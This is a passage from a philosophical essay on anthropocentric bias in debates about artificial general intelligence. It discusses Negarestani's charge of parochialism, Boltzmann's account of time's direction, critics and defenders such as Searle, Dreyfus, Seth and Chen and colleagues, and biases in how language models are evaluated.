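He calls the proponents' approach *hard parochialism*. Hard parochialists notice that intelligent behaviour is everywhere in nature, infer that enough of it would make a general intelligence, and try to collect and combine the pieces. He says many are drawn to panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind, or to the view that everything computes. Le also applies the label to the sceptics. But like the talk, the passage he quotes from the book describes only people who overestimate common intelligent behaviours,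 so it is clearer to keep the label for them.

### Functional mirroring

Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, instead defines the human by what humans can do. On this view, the distinctive human ability is self-determination and self-revision, and this kind of rational agency has no biological essence. If that is what "human" means, AGI should resemble us in having this ability, because an artificial system that could not revise its beliefs and aims in response to reasons would lack what makes us generally intelligent. But it need not be made like us or experience the world as we do.

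The talk calls this resemblance *functional mirroring*. In the book, AGI should "functionally converge" on the conditions and capacities behind human thought and action. "Converge" is the better term because a mirror image copies an original, whereas two things can converge from different starting points. Bats and birds, for instance, evolved flight separately, and their wings are built differently.

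Negarestani considers someone who stops at functional mirroring still a parochialist, though of a milder kind. He calls this *soft parochialism* and thinks it is necessary because engineers have no other example of a creature that gives reasons and revises itself, so they have to start from what humans can do. He thinks it is not sufficient because they may copy the human way of doing something when they only needed the function.

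One of his examples is keeping track of the order of events. Any agent that learns from the world has to arrange its impressions in a sequence and be aware of that sequence. But its memory could be very different from ours, or its language could handle tense differently. An engineer who gave a machine human short-term memory because "that is how minds follow events" would be confusing one way of meeting the requirement with the requirement itself.

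Negarestani makes a similar complaint about tests. Making a good cup of coffee is a familiar challenge for AI, and he asks why an AGI would want to make coffee that suits human taste. This objection is only partly fair. A machine doesn't have to enjoy coffee to find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen, and finding them takes skills that are useful elsewhere. He is right, though, that the standard of *good* coffee depends on human taste, and a machine that failed to meet it might lack only information about that taste.

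### Transcendental structures

To get beyond soft parochialism, Negarestani thinks researchers must examine what he calls the transcendental structures of human experience. The adjective comes from Kant, who used it for enquiry into what makes experience and knowledge of objects possible. Kant thought that humans necessarily experience things in space and time and organise them with a fixed set of basic concepts, such as cause. Negarestani follows Hegel in treating such conditions as changeable, and he greatly lengthens the list:

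- *physiological*: the nervous system and the way the body moves
- *linguistic*: what a natural language can express, and its logical structure
- *paradigmatic*: the frameworks within which scientists build theories
- *social*: historical, economic, cultural and political arrangements

These conditions both enable and restrict experience, and they affect one another. For example, a language makes some distinctions easy to draw, and a science developed in that language will probably start with them. In Negarestani's view, the conditions therefore also limit scientific descriptions, including any description of intelligence.

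People can build new ways of organising experience, so they are not confined to the ones they have. Negarestani and Mackay discuss the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that constructing new formal languages could open up such ways. They mention geometry as a parallel. For two thousand years Euclid's geometry seemed the only possible one, and Kant built it into his account of how humans perceive space. In the nineteenth century Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces that nobody can picture, and Einstein later used Riemann's mathematics in his theory of gravity. Physicists still see their surroundings much as Euclid would have, but they no longer assume that the universe must have the same geometry.

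Negarestani argues that people who reject anthropocentrism are especially likely to fall back into it. Every description of intelligence carries traces of the standpoint from which it was made. Unlike theorists who knowingly use humans as their model, those who declare humans irrelevant have no reason to look for these traces. If they also dismiss rational self-criticism as a human peculiarity, they lose the means of finding them, and will mistake some accident of human experience for a feature of intelligence as such. In a passage that Le quotes, Negarestani calls such people "the servants of that very conservative concept of the human" they wanted to escape.

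The book criticises the popular idea of a superintelligence that is utterly unlike us. According to Le, Negarestani points out that the same stories give this alien mind personal autonomy, organised goals, values and a wish to improve itself, all of which presuppose some self-knowledge. These are human traits, but on Negarestani's own account they are also among the abilities that any general intelligence needs. The example therefore shows people relying on sapience while calling it irrelevant, rather than copying an accident of human biology or culture.

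The more general argument also depends on conflating the rejection of reason-giving as part of a theory of intelligence with the rejection of reason as a way to check the theory. A theorist can do the first without the second, just as a chemist uses language to study acids without mentioning language in her account of what an acid is. Researchers who compare crows, octopuses and apes often do this. They don't measure an octopus by its sapience, but they work hard to find out whether a test favours animals with hands or good colour vision. Hostility to anthropocentrism may make some people careless, but it leads researchers like these to check their tests more carefully.

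### Humans as a toy model

The imaginary automaton Kanzi is one toy model, and the talk's title describes humans as another, a "toy model AGI". Negarestani distinguishes small toy models, which simplify a single theory, from big ones, which combine several theories, even seemingly incompatible ones such as general relativity and quantum mechanics. A toy model of general intelligence has to be big because it draws on physics, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, developmental psychology, linguistics and computer science.

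Treating humans as the toy means describing ourselves as if we were an artificial system whose workings we had to specify. Such a description rests on two kinds of assumptions. Some belong to the theories in use, such as a particular account of how memory works. Others come from the position of the people describing, who have human senses, speak human languages and remember the past but not the future. Scientists routinely argue about the theories, but Negarestani thinks they pay too little attention to their own position, and that until they do, they can't distinguish the features any mind must have from those their own minds happen to have.

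He calls the result an outside view of ourselves. Xenogothic's *Artificial Mythologies a Sad Lonely Constellation* (2019) quotes the book's explanation that this view shows what we are "in virtue of what we are determinably not". For example, if engineers built a reasoner with no body and it reasoned well, people would learn that having a body is a fact about humans and not a requirement for reasoning, which they could not have learned by studying only themselves.

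Moynihan reports that the book treats the "view from nowhere" as a task that reason has to undertake, and Negarestani does not claim to have reached such a view. The talk recommends that AGI researchers try to build minds while philosophers and scientists criticise human experience, rather than wait for that criticism to finish. Attempts to build minds would expose assumptions about them, and better self-criticism would improve the attempts.

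### Boltzmann and the direction of time

The worked example is the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who tried in the late nineteenth century to explain why so many processes run only one way. Smoke spreads out from a chimney, but nobody has seen it flow back in. The second law of thermodynamics describes this pattern in terms of a quantity called entropy, which does not decrease in an isolated system.

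Boltzmann's explanation relied on counting. Ten molecules that can each be in the left or right half of a box have 1,024 possible arrangements. Only one puts all ten on the left, while 252 put five on each side. An exact arrangement is a *microstate*, and what an observer can measure, such as the number on each side, is a *macrostate*. A macrostate with more microstates has higher entropy. If the molecules move more or less at random, an uneven gas will very probably become more even, because there are more ways for it to be even.

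This explanation faces a difficulty, because the laws that govern the molecules have no preferred direction in time. A film of two molecules colliding shows an equally lawful collision when played backwards. Boltzmann nevertheless seemed to derive a direction from these laws. He divided the molecules' velocities into small ranges and calculated how collisions would move molecules from one range to another. He concluded that a quantity he called H, equivalent to minus the entropy, could only fall, whatever velocities the molecules had at the start.

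Negarestani traces the direction to Boltzmann's assumption, called the *Stosszahlansatz*, that the velocities of molecules about to collide are unrelated. Boltzmann made no such assumption about molecules that had just collided. We expect a collision to leave two molecules correlated, even if they never meet again, yet we don't expect any correlation between two that will meet but haven't yet. Since the laws work equally well in both directions, nothing at the molecular level justifies this difference. Negarestani concludes that Boltzmann had taken the one-way character of the world as we experience it and imposed it on a description that was supposed to explain it.

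A simple model by the mathematician Mark Kac shows how such an assumption works. Ten white balls sit at ten places around a ring, and two of the ten gaps between them are marked. At each step, every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a mark. Now assume, as Boltzmann did with molecules, that the balls about to cross a mark are always a fair sample of the whole ring. Then at each step a fifth of the white balls turn black and a fifth of the black balls turn white. The surplus of white over black shrinks by 40% each time, from 10 to 6 to 3.6, and after ten steps it should be about 0.06, an almost perfect mixture.

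In fact, all the balls are white again after ten steps, because each has crossed both marks and changed colour twice. The rule for moving the balls works equally well backwards. If we assume that the balls that have *just* crossed a mark are a fair sample, the same arithmetic makes the colours mix towards the past. With a huge ring and randomly placed marks, the assumption predicts the colours well for a long time, but the direction of the mixing comes entirely from the assumption.

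Boltzmann came to doubt his own solution. Counting microstates gives as much reason to expect high entropy in the past as in the future. If all we know is that a glass contains a half-melted ice cube, most of the arrangements that fit this observation lead to a more melted cube in an hour, but most of them also came *from* a more melted cube an hour ago. But we believe that someone put a bigger cube in the glass. So we need to explain why entropy was so low earlier, not why it rises. Boltzmann suggested that the two directions of time are like up and down, which differ at any place on Earth but not in the universe as a whole. Living beings would call the direction of lower entropy "the past" wherever they were.

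The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom Negarestani quotes, concluded that if the universe's entropy reached a peak, stayed there for a very long time and then fell, people living during the fall would experience time in the opposite direction from us. They would therefore also think of entropy as rising, and the two populations could never learn of each other.

Negarestani is right that the assumption about collisions has a direction in time built into it. Boltzmann's colleague Josef Loschmidt had already objected that if every molecule's velocity were reversed, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall. It is less clear that the direction comes from human experience. Many physicists now trace it to the extremely low entropy of the early universe. If they are right, molecules that have yet to meet are very nearly uncorrelated for a reason that has nothing to do with observers,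 and beings with entirely different nervous systems would find the same assumption useful.

On that view, our sense of time reflects a fact about the part of the universe we live in. Memory probably depends on this fact, because making a lasting record increases entropy somewhere. An AGI on Earth would therefore remember the past and not the future, for the same reason we do. Our sense of time would be parochial relative to the universe as a whole, but not relative to any machine we could build. Negarestani could accept much of this, since he doesn't regard the felt direction of time as a complete illusion. He wants physics to explain it as a local perspective, not as a feature of reality everywhere.

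### From physics to intelligence

Negarestani describes the link between Boltzmann and AGI as speculative, and Urbanomic's *Some Unsettling Kantian News*, an excerpt from the book's chapter on Boltzmann, introduces the case as a digression. The clearest lesson of the case is about method. Boltzmann derived a result with a direction from laws that had none, so people knew to look for another premise that must have supplied it.

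The same check works on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Their definition mentions no human ability, but its rankings depend partly on the choice of a reference machine, and a human standpoint could enter through that choice. This example supports the claim about smuggling better than the Boltzmann case, because it concerns a theory of intelligence.

But the check requires knowing what the result should look like without the hidden premise. Physicists knew this from the time-symmetric laws. We have no comparable guide to what a theory of intelligence would look like without the influence of human grammar, or of an economy that rewards some skills more than others. We may suspect that these have shaped the theory, but we have no way to find out how much.

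The first of Negarestani's two further conclusions is that agents could have very different kinds of awareness of time. In the excerpt, his imaginary automaton's awareness of past, present and future is "a contingent construct" of how it responds to things and remembers them. The conclusion is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the physics of entropy. Engineers can already pause a program, copy it and restore it from a backup. If such a program were an agent, two agents could share a single past, and one of them could go through the same afternoon twice.

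The other conclusion targets hard parochialists who think that statistical prediction is enough for general intelligence. A correlation alone doesn't show what causes what, as with the barometer and the storm. Negarestani argues that statistics gets its apparent power to explain causes from assumptions about what comes first. According to Le, an appendix to the book uses Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with our memories, to argue that a purely inductive reasoner takes the reliability of its own records for granted. The appendix concludes that general intelligence needs several methods of enquiry.

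This is a good argument against predicting from data alone, but few AI researchers do that. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs some built-in expectations, and a designer can include the expectation that causes come before their effects. A system that acts can also experiment, for instance by holding the barometer's needle still and seeing whether the storm comes anyway. The five-minute hypothesis doesn't rule out inductive machines any more than it rules out historians, because humans are no better placed than machines to prove that their records are reliable.

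### Gaps in the argument

The charge against both camps depends on the claim that every concept of general intelligence that starts from the narrow picture is either too thick or too thin. Negarestani argues for thinness partly on the grounds that hard parochialists see only a difference of degree between general intelligence and common intelligent behaviour. However, a difference of degree can still support a useful classification. Mountains differ from hills only in size, with no agreed boundary between them, yet the word "mountain" does not apply to every bump in the ground.

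Some concepts of general intelligence are also neither thick nor thin. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, for example, requires only success at many goals in many environments. It does not require neurons or human feelings, so machines can qualify. It still distinguishes between cases, since humans have much of this capacity and thermostats and slime moulds have very little. Negarestani could object that it leaves out judgement and self-revision, which would make it the wrong concept by his standards but not an empty one.

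Sceptics have more options too. One might agree with Negarestani that humans are distinctive because they make claims and answer for them, but argue that no machine will ever be answerable in the right way. That argument may be mistaken, but it does not rest on a biological picture of the human. Another sceptic might hold only that present methods will fail, which is compatible with almost any view of what humans are.

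The remaining claim is that the two camps share a premise. The talk introduces it with the words "There is a story here" and describes both positions in general terms, without quoting a sceptic or a proponent who holds this picture of the human. The evidence for a shared premise is mainly that it would explain both positions, but there are simpler explanations. For example, a proponent who defines intelligence as success in many environments may have no theory of what makes humans human, and so none to share with the sceptics.

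Negarestani's list of deflated approaches includes one that fits badly, the view that emulating the physical substrate (in humans, the brain) would be enough for AGI. Its proponents tie the mind closely to biology, as he predicts, but they don't reduce it to pattern-finding and problem-solving. An exact working copy of an adult's brain, if one were possible, would presumably preserve her language and her ability to argue, the capacities he says hard parochialists leave out.

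Both the talk and the book also make the stronger argument that people who discard the idea of rational agency can no longer separate what is essential in the human from what is accidental. This gives a reason to suspect that they have kept some accidental human trait, but confirming it requires naming the trait and showing where it enters the theory, as Negarestani does with Boltzmann. Le, who defends the book's main anti-humanist target, goes further and argues that some of the book's objections are to positions nobody holds.

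Showing that the two camps' views have a common origin would not show that either camp is wrong. Two people might believe a bridge is unsafe because of a rumour, and the bridge might still be unsafe. A sceptic's requirement is flawed if it excludes machines for a reason irrelevant to intelligence, and a proponent's definition is flawed if it admits systems that plainly lack intelligence. Finding these flaws requires examining what particular people have argued, but it doesn't require a theory of what the two camps have in common.

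## How the charge fares against named sceptics and proponents

To apply the charge fairly to both camps, we can call an argument parochial if it needs the premise that some feature of human minds is essential, and its author gives no reason for that premise except that humans have the feature. Suppose someone claims that no machine could think unless it slept. If her only reason is that people sleep, the argument is parochial. If she says that any system that keeps learning must sometimes stop taking in new information to sort what it already has, she may be wrong, but she has given a further reason, which engineers could check on a machine.

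A bad argument can pass this test, and an argument that fails it can still have a true conclusion. The test applies to individual arguments, so the same writer may pass with one and fail with another.

### Searle and Dreyfus

John Searle held that only something with causal powers equivalent to the brain's can think. He meant the powers by which brains produce understanding, much as stomachs have the power to digest. This sounds like a preference for biology, but his Chinese Room was supposed to show that running a program can't by itself supply these powers. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulation of a fire to burn something.

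Searle never said that thinking needed a human brain, or even neurons. He allowed that Martians made of quite different stuff might think, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the right powers. He left it to science to find out which materials have those powers. His reason for denying that a program is enough for thinking would apply equally to a Martian running one, so his argument isn't parochial.

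The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. A post on the Humanist Discussion Group extends this reply to language models, and compares looking for understanding in a network's weights to looking for it in single neurons. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. A bigger problem is that Searle never identified the causal powers he thought understanding requires, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them. His argument is fair, but it becomes parochial if a reader assumes those powers are whatever is inside our skulls.

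Searle's conclusion is also about understanding, and a machine could be generally intelligent without understanding if the definition counts only success. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one could add understanding as a dimension of AGI, but leave it out because they see no falsifiable test for it.

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers hoped to give computers common sense in the form of facts and rules. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver hears the engine labouring and changes gear without consulting a rule. She couldn't list everything she responds to, and any rule she offered would have exceptions that needed further rules. Dreyfus thought explicit reasoning depends on this kind of embodied coping.

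The charge of parochialism does not apply to that argument. Rules cannot cover every situation because situations vary without limit, which has nothing to do with humans in particular. The argument also counts more against AI built on written rules than against AI in general. Neural networks learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules, and Dreyfus was less dismissive of them.

In a 2007 paper he went further, arguing that for a machine to find things significant as we do, its designers would have to model a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, ways of moving and cultural background. His reason was that what matters to a creature depends on what it needs. A creature sees a chair as something to sit on only if it has legs that get tired. But this supports a conclusion only about *human* significance. Different things would matter to a machine with eight arms, and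 it might be just as intelligent. The charge of parochialism therefore applies if someone uses the argument to show that general intelligence needs a human body, but not if the argument is limited to machines meant to share our sense of what matters. Even that narrower conclusion now looks too strong. Language models have no bodies, yet they often guess correctly what people will find rude or urgent, so a written record of human reactions can partly substitute for having them.

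### Landgrebe and Smith

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems in a way that would let them run inside a computer. The planets are easy to model because the same forces keep acting on the same bodies. In a brain or an economy, new kinds of interaction keep appearing, so a modeller's data may describe a system that has since changed.

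The mathematical premise, if true, applies to a crow's brain, a rainforest and the stock market as well as to the human brain. The weak point is the step from the brain to machines in general. The two premises show at most that engineers can't create AGI by modelling the human nervous system. To conclude that they can't create it at all, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that nothing unlike a brain could do what a brain does. But a pocket calculator does sums without modelling anyone's neurons. If the only support for the extra premise is that our own intelligence comes from a brain, the argument fails the test.

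Landgrebe and Smith have a better version of the argument, which starts from the task. Conversations and societies are complex systems too, so a machine that has learned from past conversations has only a sample, and the next one may be unlike any of them. This version avoids the charge of parochialism because any learner would face the difficulty. But children face it too, and they manage. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains don't cope by computing a model, but then they have to explain why a machine could not also cope in some other way. Language models also handle new conversations much better than the argument implies.

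### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth looks like the sort of sceptic Negarestani has in mind, because he ties the mind to living matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

His claim, however, is about consciousness, which he separates from intelligence. Seth borrows Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is based on what a system can do. He says a machine could in principle behave intelligently without feeling anything. He is therefore a sceptic about AGI only if some of the intelligence it requires depends on consciousness, a possibility he leaves open.

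He also doesn't make humans the standard. He thinks bats are probably conscious, allows that life need not be based on carbon, and doesn't claim that a conscious artefact is impossible. His reasons concern differences between brains and digital computers. In a computation, only the order of the steps matters, but in a brain, exact timing, electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells may matter too. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, also require particular materials.

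Critics have challenged Seth's reasons. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to surprising abilities in very simple systems, and argues that anyone is very unlikely to be able to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that Seth shows that brains have non-computational features that *could* be essential to consciousness, but gives no strong evidence that they are. This last objection is the strongest, because a list of differences between brains and computers doesn't show which differences matter. Still, Seth does give reasons, even if they are inconclusive, so the charge of parochialism doesn't hold against him.

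### Brain emulation and Bayesian accounts

Among proponents of AGI, those who want to emulate the brain seem the most attached to the human case. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed scanning a brain in enough detail to copy its working parts, then running the copy on a computer. But they claim only that this would be enough for human intelligence. They chose the human brain because it is known to produce intelligence, and other systems may produce it too. If Seth is right about timing and chemistry, a copy of the wiring alone might leave out something important. They would then have misjudged how much detail to copy, but that error isn't parochial. Landgrebe and Smith's sceptical argument, by contrast, depends on modelling the brain being the only route to AGI.

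On Bayesian accounts of intelligence, an agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. A traditional argument for keeping those probabilities consistent with one another is based on betting. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. A human, a Martian or a machine would lose the same 20p, so this argument isn't parochial.

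The betting argument doesn't settle which probabilities to start with, so a human sense of what is simple could influence that choice, as it could influence the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure. A Bayesian whose only defence of her starting probabilities was that they seem natural to us would fail the test.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, suspect a human bias in the concept of an agent, and would also look for intelligence in distributed systems with no clear boundary. They argue that AI researchers have taken assumptions such as utility maximisation from models of human thinking and economic behaviour without asking whether artificial systems need them. But an assumption's origin doesn't show that it lacks support, as the betting argument illustrates. Gardner and Baulin also complain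 that broad definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Such breadth may make a definition useless, but it hardly shows that the definition is modelled too closely on humans.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence. The claim wasn't new. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had compared earlier models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow by later standards but general-purpose. Chen and his co-authors added the direct accusation that their opponents hold machines to human-centred standards.

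According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. It need not be perfect or cover every field, and it can exist without a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 study, people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The second tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors think leading models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence,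 current LLMs do too".

Read this way, the argument passes. Performance that we would accept as proof of general intelligence in a person also counts as proof in a machine, and nothing follows about minds that do other things well. But the article starts from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous discussion of the article, that this is itself a human standard. Chen and his co-authors say that people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent, but an alien that lacked some core human ability, such as controlling movement, would not meet their starting definition. Story is right about the wording, although Chen and his co-authors could fix it by treating the human range as one way to qualify among others.

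They accuse critics who say that general intelligence needs a body of bias, noting that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Will Conner replies in the same discussion that, as far as he knows, no serious expert requires a *human* body, and that many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. These critics want a system that gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it. That reason passes the test, so the accusation doesn't apply to them, though it would apply to anyone who used Dreyfus's demand for a body like ours against AGI in general. Hawking is also a poor example, because he grew up able-bodied and the critics care about how intelligence develops as well as how it is expressed. However, the critics can't assume that feedback has to come through limbs, since a program that runs its own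 code, reads the error message and tries again is also getting feedback.

Conner also finds it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals of its own. Chen and his co-authors offer the Oracle of Delphi as a counterexample, understood as something that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner reasonably wants more argument from them. But he gives no reason for his requirement beyond its plausibility. Since humans are the obvious case of goal-forming intelligence, he needs a further reason to be sure of passing the test.

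### Replies to Chen and his co-authors

Tim Maudlin objects, in comments on Daily Nous, that doing what humans do can't be enough for intelligence. A big enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to anything a tester might type, but no one would call the table intelligent. Covering every 100-character message written with 30 symbols would take about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ entries, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, and he is right if the question is whether intelligence *is* good behaviour. But size matters for explaining what language models do, because they are much too small to contain such a table and must use a more compact method.

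In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, Edward Feser similarly distinguishes what intelligence is from how we detect it. The distinction doesn't favour humans, and Chen and his co-authors could accept it, since they offer behaviour as evidence of intelligence.

Maudlin also denies that it is biased to judge people and machines differently on the same behaviour. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but she should look harder if she knows that people have been making convincing fakes. Our judgements of behaviour can likewise depend on knowing that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models. The charge of parochialism fails against Maudlin because he treats likeness to us as evidence and not as a requirement, and he would find the inference from behaviour much more plausible for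 an evolved alien made of silicon. Still, evidence about how a system works, when available, should outweigh evidence about its origins. In the same discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner mentions research that attributes algorithm-like processing to language models, based on experiments on their internal activity.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues directly from how the systems work that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, but they know that language models work by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism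 couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

Vannacci doesn't assume that thinking needs anything human, and he accepts that AGI is possible in principle. But his standard would make intelligence depend on people not understanding how it works, so humans would stop meeting it if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain most of what one would want to know, such as how it gets a proof right. Bergen himself says that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

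Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that good benchmark results don't show the flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant. Models may have trained on similar questions, and they remain sensitive to small changes in wording. These complaints easily pass the test, because we would want any general intelligence to be robust in new conditions.

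Their argument from mechanism starts from the point that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. It would be parochial to conclude that a model lacks judgement merely because it judges differently from us. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe overconfidence in the models, which is a fault in any judge. Language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators, yet stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the humans lowered their confidence or withheld judgement.

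They discount models' solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. They were discussing isolated problems, including some from a list by Paul Erdős, and they note that some had remained unsolved because they were obscure. If mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge worked on with Claude, it would be harder to discount in the same way.

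One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests comparing models only with humans who use the same energy and space. Otherwise, he says, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. But a cannonball falls short of flight because it can't steer, and using less powder wouldn't change that. The amount of energy the brain uses is a fact about human biology, so the proposal fails the test unless there is some reason why intelligence must use little energy.

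The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is badly framed. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This view fits the uneven profiles of current models. It also means that removing bias from the tests would not be enough to settle the dispute, since two unbiased judges might still care about different abilities.

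### Finding the fault in tests

Philosophers and AI researchers have developed tools for catching this kind of error in experiments. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 when writing about comparisons between humans and other animals. Millière and Rathkopf explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that the error combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated view of how good humans are at it.

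Buckner later applied the idea to neural networks. Critics often say that a child can learn to recognise a new object from one or two examples, while a network needs thousands of pictures. Buckner replied that these critics undercount the child's experience. If each tenth of a second counts as a new view, a child who turns a toy over in her hands for a minute has seen 600 views of it. Her brain may also replay some of them later.

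This correction works less well for language, because counting glances adds no words to what a child has heard. Chen and his co-authors say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi answers in Daily Nous that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large to dismiss in this way. Whether the gap matters for intelligence depends on the definition. It matters a great deal on Chollet's, which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns.

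Millière and Rathkopf begin from the distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard in ideal conditions. A student may know the material and fail through nerves, or cheat and pass without knowing it. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf say that with language models, researchers worry almost exclusively about success without competence.

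They call the neglect of undeserved failure *auxiliary oversight*. Their examples include a study of nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which the verb has to agree with a distant noun. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models were tested without this preparation. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

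*Mechanistic chauvinism*, their other bias, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds in a different way from humans. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different procedure, because the procedure works on sums that are new to the model. A model that had only memorised a long list of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the list.

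A determined defender could abuse the idea of auxiliary factors by using one to explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss such a dispute about puzzles with strings of letters. Language models did well on these puzzles, but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Defenders blamed poor counting, not poor reasoning by analogy. That excuse is respectable because it can be tested: if counting is the problem, models that can use a program to count should do well again.

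Their remedy for mechanistic chauvinism is also less neutral than it looks. They warn that if a competence is defined partly by its physical make-up, silicon systems will lack it by definition, whatever experiments show. To avoid this, they would compare only the algorithms that humans and models use. That rule is sensible for studying grammar or addition, but applied to understanding it would rule out Searle's view in advance, even though he regarded the necessary causal powers as an empirical question.

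### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

Anthropocentric bias is easy to confuse with anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting a system with a human trait on too little evidence, as when someone tells a tired-sounding chatbot to get some rest. Someone who denies that a program can add because it doesn't carry the one as schoolchildren do is being anthropocentric, because he applies a human standard without justifying it. Correcting one bias can produce the other, and Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers became anthropocentric out of a reasonable wish not to be anthropomorphic.

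Anthropocentrism can also combine with anthropomorphism. Seth thinks anthropocentrism leads people to treat language as the mark of a special human mind, and anthropomorphism then leads them to credit a fluent machine with our other special qualities, including consciousness. He therefore objects to saying that models "hallucinate", since hallucinations are experiences. He prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it.

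In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) searched hundreds of thousands of research articles for anthropomorphic language and found that it was common and becoming more so. They identify five assumptions behind it, including that language models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on benchmarks made for humans. They grant that such assumptions are often useful but think they may hold research back.

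An experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe counts against the assumption about natural language. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can work on a problem by repeatedly refining its internal state, without writing anything down. In one question, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something is too big, and the model had to identify what that was. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks". Talking a problem through is evidently only one way to spend more effort on it.

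### In defence of a human yardstick

Anyone studying general intelligence has to begin with an example, and humans are the one nearly everybody accepts. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hendrycks and others defend human-level definitions of AGI on these grounds. On this defence, the reason for using humans is that a definition has to fit the agreed cases, not just that we are human.

Millière and Rathkopf, like Negarestani, accept that research has to start from human abilities. They adopt the philosopher Ali Boyle's suggestion to treat these abilities as a first guide, not as conditions that every mind must meet. Researchers can then revise their categories as they learn how the models work, and may end up with some that don't fit humans at all.

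The other defence is practical. People want to know whether a machine can teach their children or manage a warehouse, and its skill at tasks no human needs is irrelevant to that. Nils Nilsson proposed that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for. This justifies using AGI scorecards to measure what machines can do for us, but not treating a low score as proof of low intelligence, just as a poor mark in English doesn't show that a French novelist can't write.

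Even people who agree to use humans as the reference point may find some comparisons of generality impossible. Kenny Easwaran says in Daily Nous that humans are clearly more general than thermostats and probably more general than many animals. But he thinks some animals, and now some artificial systems, are too different from us for either to count as more general. It is often useful to measure how far such a system's abilities overlap with ours, but that measurement can't rank the abilities outside the overlap.

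### Explaining a belief by bias

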